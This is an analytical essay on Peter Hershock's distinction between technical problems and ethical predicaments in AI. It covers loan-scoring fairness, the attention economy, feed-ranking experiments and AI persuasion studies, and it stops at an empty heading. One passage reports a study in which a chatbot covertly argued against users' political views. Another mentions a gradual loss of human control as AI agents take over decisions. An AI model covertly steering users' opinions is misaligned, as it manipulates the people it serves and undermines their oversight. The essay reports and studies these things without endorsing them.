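# Peter Hershock's distinction between technical problems and ethical predicaments in AI

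## What Hershock means by a problem and a predicament

Peter D. Hershock is an intercultural philosopher at the East-West Center, a research and education institute in Honolulu. According to the notice for his talk *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity*, he uses Buddhist ideas to think about present-day public questions, mainly emerging technologies. He distinguishes technical problems, which better engineering could solve, from ethical predicaments, which are conflicts among human values that no engineering can remove. He holds that the gravest harms of artificial intelligence are ethical predicaments, and most of what he says about AI depends on this distinction.

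Hershock drew the distinction well before he applied it to AI. In an essay on terrorism, *From Vulnerability to Virtuosity* (2003), he still wrote of "solutions" to suffering, which people would have to improvise case by case. He set out the distinction in full in the last chapter of *Buddhism in the Public Sphere* (2006), in a discussion of schooling, and restated it more briefly in *Higher Education, Globalization and the Critical Emergence of Diversity* (2010). He then applied it to AI in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (2020), an article for the *Hualin International Journal of Buddhist Studies*. The fullest treatment is his 2021 book *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*, which Hongladarom (2022) reviewed for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*. His published conversation with the researcher Theodoor Richard, *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (2022),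 is a shorter introduction.

### The two definitions

For Hershock, people have a problem when their usual means of meeting a need or achieving an aim stops working, and they look for another means to the same end. His example in 2010 was the petrol-electric hybrid car. When fuel costs too much, the hybrid engine cuts the cost and drivers go on driving as before. What he calls "automobile culture" stays intact, because nobody had to question the aim.

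For Hershock, a predicament is a conflict among the ends people value, so a new means of reaching them does not resolve it. Hunger is one of his recurring examples. He cited a United Nations figure of 852 million chronically hungry people in 2002, at a time of rising food surpluses. The techniques for feeding them existed. On his account, they stayed hungry because feeding them would have meant rethinking the values behind the production and distribution of food, and the world found their hunger easier to accept.

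Hershock's wording has changed slightly since 2006, when his definition required only that the conflicting ends be present together. In the 2020 article, predicaments "emerge as we become aware of conflicts" among our values. The 2006 definition is better because a conflict of values can do damage for years before anybody notices it, and it would be odd to say that the predicament began only when somebody noticed.

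### Why a predicament has no solution

Hershock's argument on this point is short, and he seldom separates its steps.

In an interview with Pastreich (2012), in *The Crisis in Education in Korea and the World*, Hershock said that problem-solving first requires an agreed set of conditions that define a solution. People might agree in advance, for instance, that success means cutting fuel bills by a third. But when the ends themselves conflict, a result that does well by one end does badly by another. Any single test of success then ranks the ends, and that ranking is what people dispute. Without a neutral test, nothing qualifies as a solution. Richard briefly gives the same reason when he introduces the 2022 conversation.

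People can get past a predicament by picking one side's test and imposing it. Hershock admits in a 2006 endnote that people can "solve" a predicament by silencing someone who has a stake in it, and he adds that this is common and tends to backfire. Strictly, then, he claims only that predicaments cannot be solved without shutting someone out, which is weaker than the slogan that they cannot be solved at all.

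For Hershock, resolving a predicament means changing the ends people pursue. He draws on two everyday uses of the word "resolution". A photograph has high resolution when it shows fine detail, and a New Year's resolution is a commitment. To resolve a predicament, people need to see in detail where the conflict comes from and commit to values and actions that conflict less. In the 2020 article, he says that this changes how people live and also "why and as whom".

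Climate change illustrates the difference between a problem and a predicament. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay that draws on Hershock's scholarship, treats electric and hybrid cars as a real solution to the problem of vehicle carbon emissions. The target is a number, and engineers can check whether a car meets it. The predicament remains because slowing climate change also means reordering economic, political and cultural values, and there is no agreed target for those. Hershock made the same point to HuffPost using the international climate talks in Copenhagen. He said every delegate would want a good, clean environment for their people, but they would disagree about what that means, and disagree even more about what each country would give up for it.

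The weakest step in Hershock's argument is the last one, from "there is no agreed end" to "the ends must change". Countries with opposed aims sign treaties, and couples who want different holidays take turns. In both cases, the parties keep their ends and settle on terms. Hershock moves freely between conflicts inside one person and conflicts between parties because he counts both as conflicts among "our own" values, but for conflicts between parties, bargaining is an obvious alternative to inner change. He told HuffPost that people need certain shared commitments, not a single point of view, and a decent treaty might meet that standard. He seems to distrust the midpoint, which is a substantive view about compromise that does not follow from his definition of a predicament. In the 2006 book he describes the Buddhist Middle Way as a refusal to take any position between two opposed ones, because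 every point on the line keeps the trouble going.

Hershock's idea of a predicament resembles the "wicked problems" of social policy that Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber named in 1973 and described by ten characteristics. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is finished, its answers are better or worse rather than true or false, and every attempt at it has consequences that planners cannot undo. Like Hershock, Rittel and Webber thought that a plural society gives planners no agreed test of success, and that social problems are never solved for good, only re-solved. Hershock's idea is narrower, because several of the ten characteristics concern uncertainty and irreversibility, which can occur even where everyone wants the same thing. A space agency with one chance to deflect an asteroid cannot rehearse the task, but it faces no significant conflict of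 values, so for Hershock it has a problem rather than a predicament. Rittel and Webber also proposed a different remedy, which was to make planning a process of argument among the parties, while Hershock expects the parties themselves to change.

### What the Buddhist premises add

In the 2020 article, Hershock bases the distinction on interdependence and karma. Interdependence, on his strong reading, means that relations are more basic than the things they relate, so a separate individual is an abstraction. Karma is the way sustained values, intentions and actions produce matching patterns of experience and opportunity. He gives the example of desire. People who grow more skilled at satisfying their desires also grow more practised at having them. Each new desire begins with a feeling of lack, so nothing they obtain contents them for long, and the habit produces more of the dissatisfaction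 that started it.

Together, these ideas imply that suffering (*duḥkha*, a word that also covers trouble and conflict) comes from people's own values, working through their relations with one another, rather than from chance, destiny or natural law. Hershock therefore concludes that duḥkha "cannot be treated effectively as a problem, but only as a predicament". An example from his 2003 essay shows why interdependence matters here. A fast-food burger ends the diner's hunger, but it harms the cow and the subsistence farmers in Central America whose land has been turned over to grazing.

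Hershock's definitions of a problem and a predicament do not depend on Buddhism. He stated them in 2010 without any Buddhist premise, and the argument about tests of success assumes only that people's ends can conflict, which hardly anyone denies. In 2006 he wrote that one can use Buddhist concepts without taking up Buddhist practice, and in the 2020 article he names liberalism, Confucianism, Islam and indigenous traditions as sources of other ideals that could guide people through a predicament.

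If all suffering is karmic, then all suffering is a predicament, but without karma much of it looks like bad luck. A child with leukaemia is ill because of a mutation, not because of anybody's values, and a drug that clears the cancer solves the problem. Hershock has a secular argument that can partly replace karma. He wrote in 2006 that technical power had grown to the point where people could supply food, shelter, health care and basic education to everyone on Earth, given time, money and commitment. Where people still go without, the explanation must therefore lie in priorities. This argument works well for hunger but not for a disease that no one yet knows how to cure, and in general it has to be made separately for each harm. A reader who sets the Buddhism aside can keep the distinction, but can't presume that the great troubles of the age are all predicaments.

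### Loan scoring

In the working paper *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, Hershock (2020) gives an example from AI that involves both a problem and a predicament. Lenders use software to predict who will repay. Some of it sorts applicants by postcode as a proxy for data on how they have handled loans, so a careful payer in a poor district may get a lower score because of the neighbours' defaults. Hershock thinks this can be fixed by using more complete data and fewer proxies. He also asks whether the gains in efficiency are worth the harm if people end up "algorithmically held hostage by their past", or by the pasts of their relatives and friends. More data will not answer that question. If anything, the fix makes it more pressing, since a score based on repayment history ties applicants more closely to their own past than a postcode did.

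The bias itself is harder to fix than Hershock allows, as shown by a theorem his paper does not discuss. Alexandra Chouldechova proved one version, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved another. Suppose two groups of 100 borrowers have default rates of 50% and 20%. A score flags 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group go on to default. By those two measures, the score performs equally well for both groups.

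| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 50 | 20 |
| Borrowers who repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Good payers flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A good payer in Group A is four times as likely to be on the wrong end of a mistake. This is not sloppy modelling. Write *p* for a group's default rate, *c* for the share of defaulters caught and *v* for the share of flagged people who default. Then the share of good payers wrongly flagged is

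*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups, only the first factor differs: it is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B. If *c* and *v* both rise to 90%, the wrongly flagged shares fall to 10% and 2.5%, but the ratio is still four to one. The disparity disappears only if the groups default at the same rate or the score wrongly flags no one.

A lender could equalise the error rates by flagging twelve more good payers in Group B, which would raise the share of good payers wrongly flagged there to 20%. But then only 16 of the 32 people flagged in Group B would default, so a flagged person's risk of default would be 80% in Group A and 50% in Group B. The lender could instead catch far fewer of Group A's defaulters. Each option keeps one reasonable standard of fairness and breaks another, and the lender can't use algebra to decide which to keep.

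This is a conflict of ends in Hershock's sense, and a clearer one than most of his own examples. Yet in the working paper he lists data fairness among the "engineering goals" that people can define and achieve computationally. By his own definition, that treats too much of the issue as technical. Still, the better model did halve both error rates. A good payer in Group A benefits when the chance of a wrongful flag drops from 20% to 10%, and nobody had to revise a value to achieve that.

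### How sharp the line is

Those results suggest an objection, which comes from working through Hershock's examples rather than from a published critic. Whether a case is a problem or a predicament seems to depend on how one describes it. Loan scoring is a problem if the task is to predict default without using postcodes, and a predicament if the task is to lend fairly. Hunger can also be described either way. It sounds like a problem because nearly everyone agrees that it should end and the means exist, but it sounds like a predicament once the description includes what people would have to give up.

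Technical work can also affect predicaments. It can reveal a conflict that people hadn't noticed. Before the fairness theorem, a well-meaning lender could suppose that one good score would satisfy everybody. Technical work can also reduce or end a conflict, because whether ends conflict mostly depends on the means available. Warm houses and clean air are hard to combine in a town that has only coal to burn. If the town could get a cleaner fuel at the same price, much of the conflict would disappear without any change in the townspeople's values.

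Hershock can agree that whether a case looks like a problem depends on how it is described. He told HuffPost that a society with shared values, or at least the pretension of them, can "reduce" what it faces to problems. In 2006 he had said that people solve a problem within agreed limits on what counts as relevant, and that in complex situations the harms appear outside those limits. So choosing a description means choosing among values. His endnote about silencing provides a usable test, though he does not put it this way. A case described as a problem can be treated as one if nobody with a stake in the outcome would reject that description's measure of success. Cutting a score's errors across the board probably passes this test, but choosing which errors to equalise does not, since a good payer in Group A and the lender have reason to want different measures.

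Hershock also objects to calling all this a matter of trade-offs, because he thinks the word hides a difference in kind between a solution and the losses that come with it. Economists will rightly answer that people weigh unlike goods every day, but the loan case favours Hershock. Someone can weight the two sorts of unfairness and have a program find the best score for those weights, but the program cannot determine what the weights should be.

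Hershock also does not deny that technical work can help. In the working paper, he allows that intelligent technology might make people feel the need for ethical deliberation sooner. The Buddhism & AI Initiative says that technologies can support the resolution of predicaments when the new habits they make possible lead toward it. A theorem that shows lenders what they are choosing between is consistent with this view.

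The coal town is a harder case for Hershock. He would have to answer with his 2006 claim that, past a certain degree of interdependence, a solution in one place creates new trouble in another. He supports this empirical generalisation with examples but doesn't count how often it holds, and sometimes it will be false. When a new fuel removes a conflict and leaves no worse one behind, engineers have solved a predicament in the ordinary sense of "solved", without silencing anybody. Hershock then has to weaken his claim that predicaments "cannot be solved" to "cannot be solved with the means we have".

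## Why Hershock counts the main risks of AI as predicaments

Hershock expects AI to do more harm than its promise of better means to almost everything would suggest, because it serves the ends people already have, and those ends conflict. Better means can end a conflict in some cases, as when a cleaner fuel lets people have both warm houses and clean air.

### The amplification argument

Hershock's argument is spread over several papers and talks. Its strongest version has six steps.

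1. Technologies scale up human values and intentions. They let people act on what they want faster, farther and in greater numbers.
2. Human values and intentions conflict, both within people and between them.
3. Technologies therefore scale up the conflicts too, unless people design and use them in ways that ease the conflicts.
4. AI does this more powerfully than earlier technologies, because it learns what people want, acts on it, and so affects what they want next.
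5. Making AI serve those wants more faithfully leaves the conflicts among them in place.
6. So an AI system that served present human values perfectly would make the conflicts among them worse.

Suppose two neighbours dispute a strip of land, and each gets a free AI lawyer that does exactly what its owner wants. They used to live with the dispute because a lawsuit would have cost more than the land was worth. Now they sue and appeal repeatedly. Neither system has malfunctioned, and making them more obedient would not help.

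But each neighbour may also want to be on good terms with the other, and a free lawyer can draft a settlement as easily as a lawsuit. In his working paper, Hershock accepts that technologies scale up values that reinforce each other as well as values that compete. But he expects conflict to grow faster than agreement because of the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and the data it yields. He thinks this business also wears down people's ability to reconsider what they want.

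The claim that AI differs from all earlier technologies is also weaker than it looks. Hershock calls older technologies "passive conductors" of human intentions, which fits a steam engine, since it doesn't learn what its passengers want. But in a footnote he counts exchange systems and marriage as technologies. Markets respond to what people want, and advertisers were shaping wants long before computers. Under his broad definition, AI differs from a market only in degree, because it is faster and can fit one person more closely. This objection is drawn from his footnote, not from a published critic. It does little harm to his argument, because the fourth step requires only that AI act "more powerfully" than earlier technologies.

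### Tools and technologies

For Hershock, a tool is an artefact that helps with a particular task. People can judge it by how well it does that task, and they can decline to use it. A technology is the wider system of practices around the tool. People take part in a technology rather than using it, and they can't simply leave. He calls the freedom to leave "exit rights".

Hershock's main example is guns. A gun is a tool that people can choose not to own, but weapons technology makes it practical to hurt someone from a distance, which changes what attack and defence mean even for people who have never touched a gun. When a police officer stops a car in a heavily armed country, the officer has to consider that the driver may have a pistol, and the driver has to consider that the officer may be nervous.

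Hershock thinks the slogan "guns don't kill, people do" directs attention only to the tool and the person holding it. At that level, a technical fix looks sensible, since a gun that recognised its registered owner would stop a child or a thief from firing it. But Hershock sees a mass shooting as the end result of a long distortion in how people relate to one another, in which shooting has come to look like a way out. Owner recognition would not correct that distortion.

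The line between tools and technologies is unclear in places. Hershock counts even an electricity grid as a tool that people can opt out of, though this seems hard for most people who live in flats. The Buddhism & AI Initiative is more careful and allows that a tool like the smartphone can become practically impossible to refuse. Hershock also qualifies the claim that people can't leave a technology. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he argued that nothing can happen without people's willing engagement and that they could withhold their data together. So the claim applies to individuals, and large groups may be more able to leave than the working paper implies.

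### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Hershock takes his division of AI risks from a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. An accident happens when a system does harm its makers did not intend, for example when skewed training data leads it to repeat old inequalities. Misuse happens when somebody uses a working system to do harm, such as fraud. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes the setting in which people make decisions. Hershock asks, for instance, what would happen to income and opportunity if schools, employers and lenders all ranked people by their predicted behaviour, which they could do accurately and lawfully.

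In the working paper, Hershock calls technical work on accidents and misuse "important" and says that robust codes of professional conduct and laws with global reach may be enough to deal with them. One of his examples is a for-profit college that uses machine learning to find single mothers, recent veterans and immigrants who might take a bad student loan. He thinks stricter rules, backed by industry-wide audits, could deal with that.

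Hershock objects to checking only for accidents and misuse, because showing that a technology can be deployed safely and fairly does not settle whether it should be deployed. A society that checks only for these will approve one application after another as each passes its tests, and it may end up with hiring, schooling and credit all built around prediction without ever having chosen that. Hershock calls this "green lighting" AI.

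He thought most of the AI ethics guidelines published by 2020 had this effect. Their stated aim was to align AI with human values, but they didn't specify which values or which should take priority, and few addressed unemployment, inequality or social cohesion. Companies and governments with a stake in AI had funded many of them, but his argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because honest people who look only at the last step before a harm would leave out the same things.

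Hershock tends to treat structural risks as predicaments, but some are problems by his own definition. For example, every school in a city might adopt admissions software because its rivals have, though all of them would rather that none had. The risk is structural because nothing has broken and nobody has misused anything. But the schools have a problem, since they agree on the goal and a rule binding all of them would achieve it, even though that solution is regulation rather than engineering. The problem becomes a predicament if some applicants do better under the software and want to keep it.

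### The alignment predicament

Hershock (2025) applies the distinction to alignment in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He describes the alignment problem as the technical task of making AI systems deliver what their designers and users want. The alignment predicament, in his account, is that human values conflict, and AI systems amplify the conflicts as they get better at predicting and shaping what people want. He says that solving the technical problem will not be enough.

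Hershock's definition of the technical task already contains a conflict, because designers and users often want different things. The designer of a video app wants the viewer to watch another clip. The viewer wants to watch it too, but also wants to be asleep by eleven. An engineer who sets out to align the app has to choose one of these desires or find a way to rank them.

Hershock had made the same point in a February 2020 talk at Harvard, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, where he warned that AI systems would give people "precisely what we have asked for and wanted". He put it more strongly in Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025), where he called aligning AI with human interests "the worst thing possible" from a Buddhist perspective and pointed to Gaza, Ukraine, domestic violence and hunger.

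The amplification argument gives a reason to fear AI that serves present human values, but it does not support the word "worst" because it does not compare such AI with AI that serves nobody's values. In a later, more measured essay, *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, Hershock (2026) writes that partnership with AI has "profound problem-solving promise" but that humanity's greatest challenges are still predicaments.

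### From captured attention to the ethical singularity

At Harvard, Hershock traced the attention economy to the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Print and broadcast companies sold advertisers the attention of mass audiences, while online platforms can sell it one person at a time. A network also becomes more valuable to each member as it grows, so a few companies end up with most of the attention.

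Online attention leaves a record of what people looked at, how they responded and what changed over time. Machine-learning systems use this record to predict what each person will want next, and the platform supplies it. Their responses give the system more to learn from, so users are both its customers and the producers of its training data. In the 2025 essay, Hershock calls the power to predict people "epistemic" and the power to produce their habits of thought and feeling "ontic". Neither power requires coercion, because people are getting what they want.

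Hershock worries that people will go on wanting the same things. At 65, he told a Harvard audience that he would not have liked to have the values he held at 16 still fed back to him. A system that modeled him perfectly at 16 and served him well might have kept him from outgrowing those values.

Lastly, Hershock claims that without freedom of attention there is no freedom of intention. To change course, people need sustained attention to notice that something is wrong, imagine alternatives and keep them in mind long enough to compare them. In the working paper, he contrasts this attention with strong desire, which he describes as certainty that one lacks something. Someone with such a desire stops preparing for other possibilities and acts out of habit or reflex.

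This is why Hershock expects conflict to grow faster than agreement. Resolving a predicament takes clarity and commitment, and both require attention. An AI system could serve the two neighbours' quarrelsome and friendly wishes equally well and still leave them worse off if neither ever stopped to think about the quarrel.

The extreme case is the ethical singularity, where people lose the chance to correct their own course. Hershock describes it with two images that don't obviously match. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite, and he says that evaluating our values will likewise take on infinite importance. In physics, a singularity lies inside a black hole from which light cannot escape, and he says that people will be equally unable to escape their conflicting values. Together, the images imply that the choice of values matters more than ever when nobody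 can make it. They fit together best as a description of the approach to the singularity, during which people increasingly need ethical judgement but become less able to exercise it.

In 2020 he estimated that this process would take perhaps ten or twenty years, compared with the two centuries industrial societies took to understand what burning fossil fuels was doing to the climate. In 2025 he still estimated one or two decades for the risks of AI. He offers no calculation for either figure.

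The weak point is the idea of a threshold. People who spend too long on their phones complain about it, set timers and delete apps, so they can still form intentions about their own attention. Hershock needs evidence that people lose this ability at some point, not just that it becomes harder to use. In his 2026 essay, he reports that heavier chatbot use correlates with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but lonely people may be more likely to talk to chatbots in the first place.

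### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

The experiments closest to Hershock's claims measure political attitudes, which are easier to measure than freedom of attention. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the feeds of American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of normal use, the extension moved those posts down in some users' feeds for a week and added more of them to other users' feeds, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

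Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of change in American partisan feeling, though both estimates are imprecise and the smallest plausible effects are close to zero.

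This supports Hershock's claim that algorithms can intensify a conflict people already have, but it gives less support to the idea that platforms profit by doing so. Neither change significantly affected reposts, likes or time spent on X, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts in general did draw more engagement than other posts, so a feed that maximises engagement might still show more hostility because it shows more politics. The controlled experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) are closer to the loop Hershock describes. In them, combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme material.

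Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which used language models to promote content such as constructive posts, posts that both parties would value, or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. That equals roughly two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The effect on the wider index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations. With the alternative rankings, people spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit.

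This gives Hershock some support, since the ordinary feeds left people a little more divided than they needed to be. But researchers eased the conflict with a technical change to the software, and nobody had to adopt new values first.

Stray and colleagues recount other feed experiments, in which researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed them less from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation. The results are evidence against any simple claim that recommendation algorithms polarise people, but they are weaker evidence against the structural claim, because a trial that changes one person's feed leaves that person's friends, newspapers and politicians as they were. If algorithms have changed what all of them write, that change affects both the treatment group and the control group. For the same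 reason, Hershock can't cite such trials as proof of structural harm.

Through chatbots, AI may be able to change what people think as well as whom they dislike. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI did this better than expert human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this power has not shown up outside such studies.

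In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

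The covert result is evidence against the more dramatic descriptions of ontic power. In Buddhistdoor Global's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, for example, Hershock compares algorithms to electrodes in the brain that cause behaviour people take for their own free choice. The open conversation shows that the power exists but requires people to take part, which fits his remark about willing engagement better than it fits the electrode comparison. Hershock could fairly reply that the covert chatbot worked against people's views, whereas he worries about systems that go along with them.

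*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* bears on that reply. Researchers instructed an AI system to strengthen people's stated views, weaken them, or talk about something other than politics. The conversations meant to weaken views made people less confident for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen views had no comparable effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots made people less polarised by speaking for a party but taking positions people did not expect from it.

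AI can move political attitudes, but the claim that it entrenches them by default has weak support. Political attitudes may also be a poor test of Hershock's mechanism, which concerns cravings and habits built up over years. A person might lose the patience to read about tax without changing their opinion on it.

### The "karmic accelerator" essay

Hershock called the digital economy a "karmic accelerator" at Harvard in 2020. The Buddhism & AI Initiative later used the phrase in the title of the essay *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, which extends his argument to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. The essay has no named author or date. An opening note describes it as "informed by the scholarship of Peter D. Hershock" and written in partnership with the Initiative, and it refers to him in the third person. According to Religion News Service, the Initiative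 launched publicly in August 2025 with Hershock in its core team of five, so the essay probably dates from then or later. It is best read as the Initiative's statement of a view Hershock largely shares.

In this version of the amplification argument, AI will worsen predicaments unless people deliberately design it to help resolve them and it is able to do so. The feed experiments suggest that this exception is a real possibility.

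The essay also describes how AI could change the values themselves as well as amplify them. Training data record what people in the past thought worth measuring and keeping, so a system trained on them inherits those priorities. As agents take over more decisions, they act on these priorities and produce new data that reflect them. The Initiative calls this danger "karmic lock-in". It adds that people are handing over judgement in more and more areas, including workplaces, warfare and government, which could lead to a gradual loss of human control. The end point is a "karmic singularity", the Initiative's term for Hershock's ethical singularity.

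AI agents strengthen the amplification argument because they can act on the anger a feed provokes, for example by filing a lawsuit against a neighbour. They can also cause people to lose control without capturing their attention. A benefits officer who receives 300 AI recommendations a day may have time to check only ten. However carefully she reads those ten, the system still decides the other 290.

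Her case is not clearly a predicament, however. If she, her employer and the claimants all want a human to catch the mistakes, they have a technical problem, and a reliable way to pick out the recommendations most likely to be wrong would do much to solve it. It becomes a predicament if her employer would rather have the 300 decisions a day than have the mistakes caught.

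## Ethical improvisation as the response

A benefits office that wants both speed and accuracy has to decide how much of each to give up, and Hershock thinks it cannot settle this by following a rulebook. He proposes ethical improvisation instead, in which people judge their aims as well as their means and keep revising their aims and conduct together, without fixed rules or a final goal set beforehand. In the working paper, he calls ethics "the art of human course correction".

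Hershock models ethical improvisation on music. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#7 Peter Hershock*, he pointed out that improvising musicians have to remember what the band has played so far to tell where the music could go. So improvising doesn't mean doing whatever comes to mind. Likewise, the benefits office knows which mistakes it made last month and whom they hurt, and this knowledge limits but doesn't dictate what it can decently do next.

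### Why no single ethics will do

One of Hershock's arguments in the 2020 article is that nobody developed virtue ethics, duty-based ethics or utilitarianism in response to new technologies, and he doubts that variations on them will be enough. He has similar doubts about Confucian ethics, and about the newer codes for computing, which treat people as independent agents using passive tools. But an old theory can still apply to new technologies. A utilitarian can count the suffering that a recommendation system causes, even though Bentham never imagined one.

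Hershock's better argument is that human values vary so much between cultures and periods that any single ethical system would have to rely on a disputed ranking of goals. A new global code would have the same defect, even if Buddhists wrote it. Talking to AI & Faith, Hershock cited Buddhism's history of treating women as subordinate to men as a warning against hardwiring any era's morality into technology.

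Hershock wants an "ethical ecosystem", in which many ethical traditions contribute to how people live with AI. This depends on his contrast between variety, which is the number of differences, and diversity, which is the degree to which differences contribute to shared flourishing. A government can require a greater variety of views around a table, and anyone can count them. A zoo has variety because it keeps many species side by side, but species sustain one another only in an ecosystem. In the 2025 essay, Hershock says that diversity requires "differing-for" others as well as differing from them.

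Suppose a hospital is writing rules for an AI system that talks to people with early dementia. A liberal on the ethics panel wants the system to get the patient's consent before telling relatives anything. A Confucian wants the family to know, since they provide the care. If the panel records both views and votes, it has variety. It has diversity if the two members work out a rule neither had proposed, such as letting patients choose, while they still can, which relatives will be told what.

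Real ecosystems are harsher than this. Foxes help to keep a rabbit population healthy by eating rabbits, and an individual rabbit may well be safer in a zoo. Ecology doesn't supply the shared flourishing Hershock wants, so he has to add it as a moral requirement that binds everyone. A religious movement that wants its law to govern all AI could join the ecosystem only by giving up what it cares about most. Hershock told Richard that people should "skillfully resist the universalization of any single perspective". This rule is reasonable and close to liberal toleration, but it is itself universal, so his improvisation has at least one fixed limit. This difficulty comes from comparing his statements, not from a published critic.

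### A standard that keeps rising

Hershock calls good improvisation "virtuosity", his translation of the Buddhist term *kuśala*. Translators often use "wholesome" or "skilful", but he reads the term as a superlative, so conduct that people now consider good falls short of it, just as bad conduct does. As he told Richard, good is better than evil "but not good enough". Virtuosic conduct sets a new standard, as a great musician changes what listeners expect of the next one. In a lecture handout, *Valuing Intelligence*, he writes that Buddhist ethics pursues "ever better lives" rather than the best life.

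The history of girls' education fits the idea of ethical improvisation. Hershock notes that past generations would have advised educating women for excellence in the home. By that standard, a school that produced superb household managers was a good one. The people who first taught girls law and medicine had to replace that standard, because meeting it more fully would only have produced better household managers.

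Hershock bases the direction of ethical improvisation on the six perfections (*pāramitās*) of Mahāyāna Buddhism: generosity, moral clarity, patience, effort, attentive poise and wisdom. He treats them as benchmarks for judging the direction of change rather than as goals to complete, since a person can always become more generous.

Hershock considers attentive poise the most crucial of the six in an economy built on capturing attention, so attention training comes first. On the podcast he described a simple test of counting ten breaths without thinking of anything else, and said he had never met anyone who could do it without having meditated. People can also train their attention by learning an instrument, a sport or a new cuisine, though he thinks Buddhism is distinctive in asking them to watch the quality of their attention as well as its object.

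The breath test shows that attention wanders, but not that people who can hold it steady make better moral choices. Richard says that ethical discussions in his university classes became more profound when students meditated first, but this is one teacher's impression, with no comparison class. Concentration can also serve dishonest ends, as it does for a card sharp. Hershock partly allows for this, since he describes Buddhist meditation as also training moral clarity (the ability to see whether one's values are leading to more conflict or less) and wisdom about how things depend on one another. So he considers attention training necessary but not enough.

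### What Hershock would have people do

The 2025 essay gives four aims for the design of AI:

- support intelligent human practices instead of gradually replacing them with "smart services"
- foster concentration rather than distraction
- promote freedom of attention and freedom of intention
- create settings in which people can work at appreciating and contributing to one another's lives

Memory is his example of a human practice worth supporting. Storing every number in a phone is convenient, but remembering is also a way of deciding what matters, so people who leave it to a device give up some of those decisions. Designers could test parts of the list by checking whether people can still do a task unaided after a month with an assistant, or by counting how often an app interrupts them. Freedom of intention is much harder to measure, and the list doesn't address users who think it over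 and still choose the distracting app.

Hershock recommends that individuals try digital fasting, which means going offline for a while to see what happens. He considers it a useful experiment but says that "you can't live like that forever" and that the person's friends and family are still online. In education, he rejects any universal curriculum. He wants schools to awaken a passion for learning and to give students the mental, emotional and bodily resources to work out for themselves what they should do. He also wants children to learn to be present, through meditation, prayer or other means.

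His proposals on data are more concrete. He suggests data collectives, an idea he credits to Alex Pentland of MIT and also proposes near the end of his 2021 book. People would deposit their data as they deposit money in a credit union, and the members would decide which algorithms could run on it. Someone could allow only medical research. Hershock would also tax data extraction, starting with companies. He compares capturing attention to felling a forest, because it destroys relationships that may not grow back, and he would tax all online activity regardless of its content.

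Hershock told the podcast that personal data "should not belong to anybody but us" and that control over it should be a universal human right. In *Beyond Digital Competition*, a paper on rivalry between the United States and China, he calls data a global "relational commons" and proposes three basic human data rights as a bridge from competition to coordination. Ownership is hard to combine with a commons. A conversation between two sisters is data about both of them, and if one deposits it for advertising and the other only for cancer research, a credit union's rules won't determine whose choice prevails. Hershock's view that relations come before individuals suggests that such cases would be normal.

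Hershock also signed a manifesto on attention, *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025), with 57 others, including Soraj Hongladarom, who had reviewed his book. They endorse regulation but call the existing efforts "merely defensive". Their main example is a 2023 European Parliament resolution on addictive design, which they say treats attention as a possession to protect and leaves individuals with a huge responsibility for controlling themselves. This objection is a little unfair, since by their own account the resolution also calls for attention-seeking features to be switched off by design.

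Bombaerts and colleagues want technology that helps people see how they depend on others, notice the moral outlook they already live by, and attend to relieving suffering. They say "we do not really know" how to design such technology. They also warn that regulators, much like companies, lack information and have mixed motives, so even well-meant rules may fail. These warnings are fair, but they leave legislators with little to enact beyond the defensive measures already available.

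### The data strike, step by step

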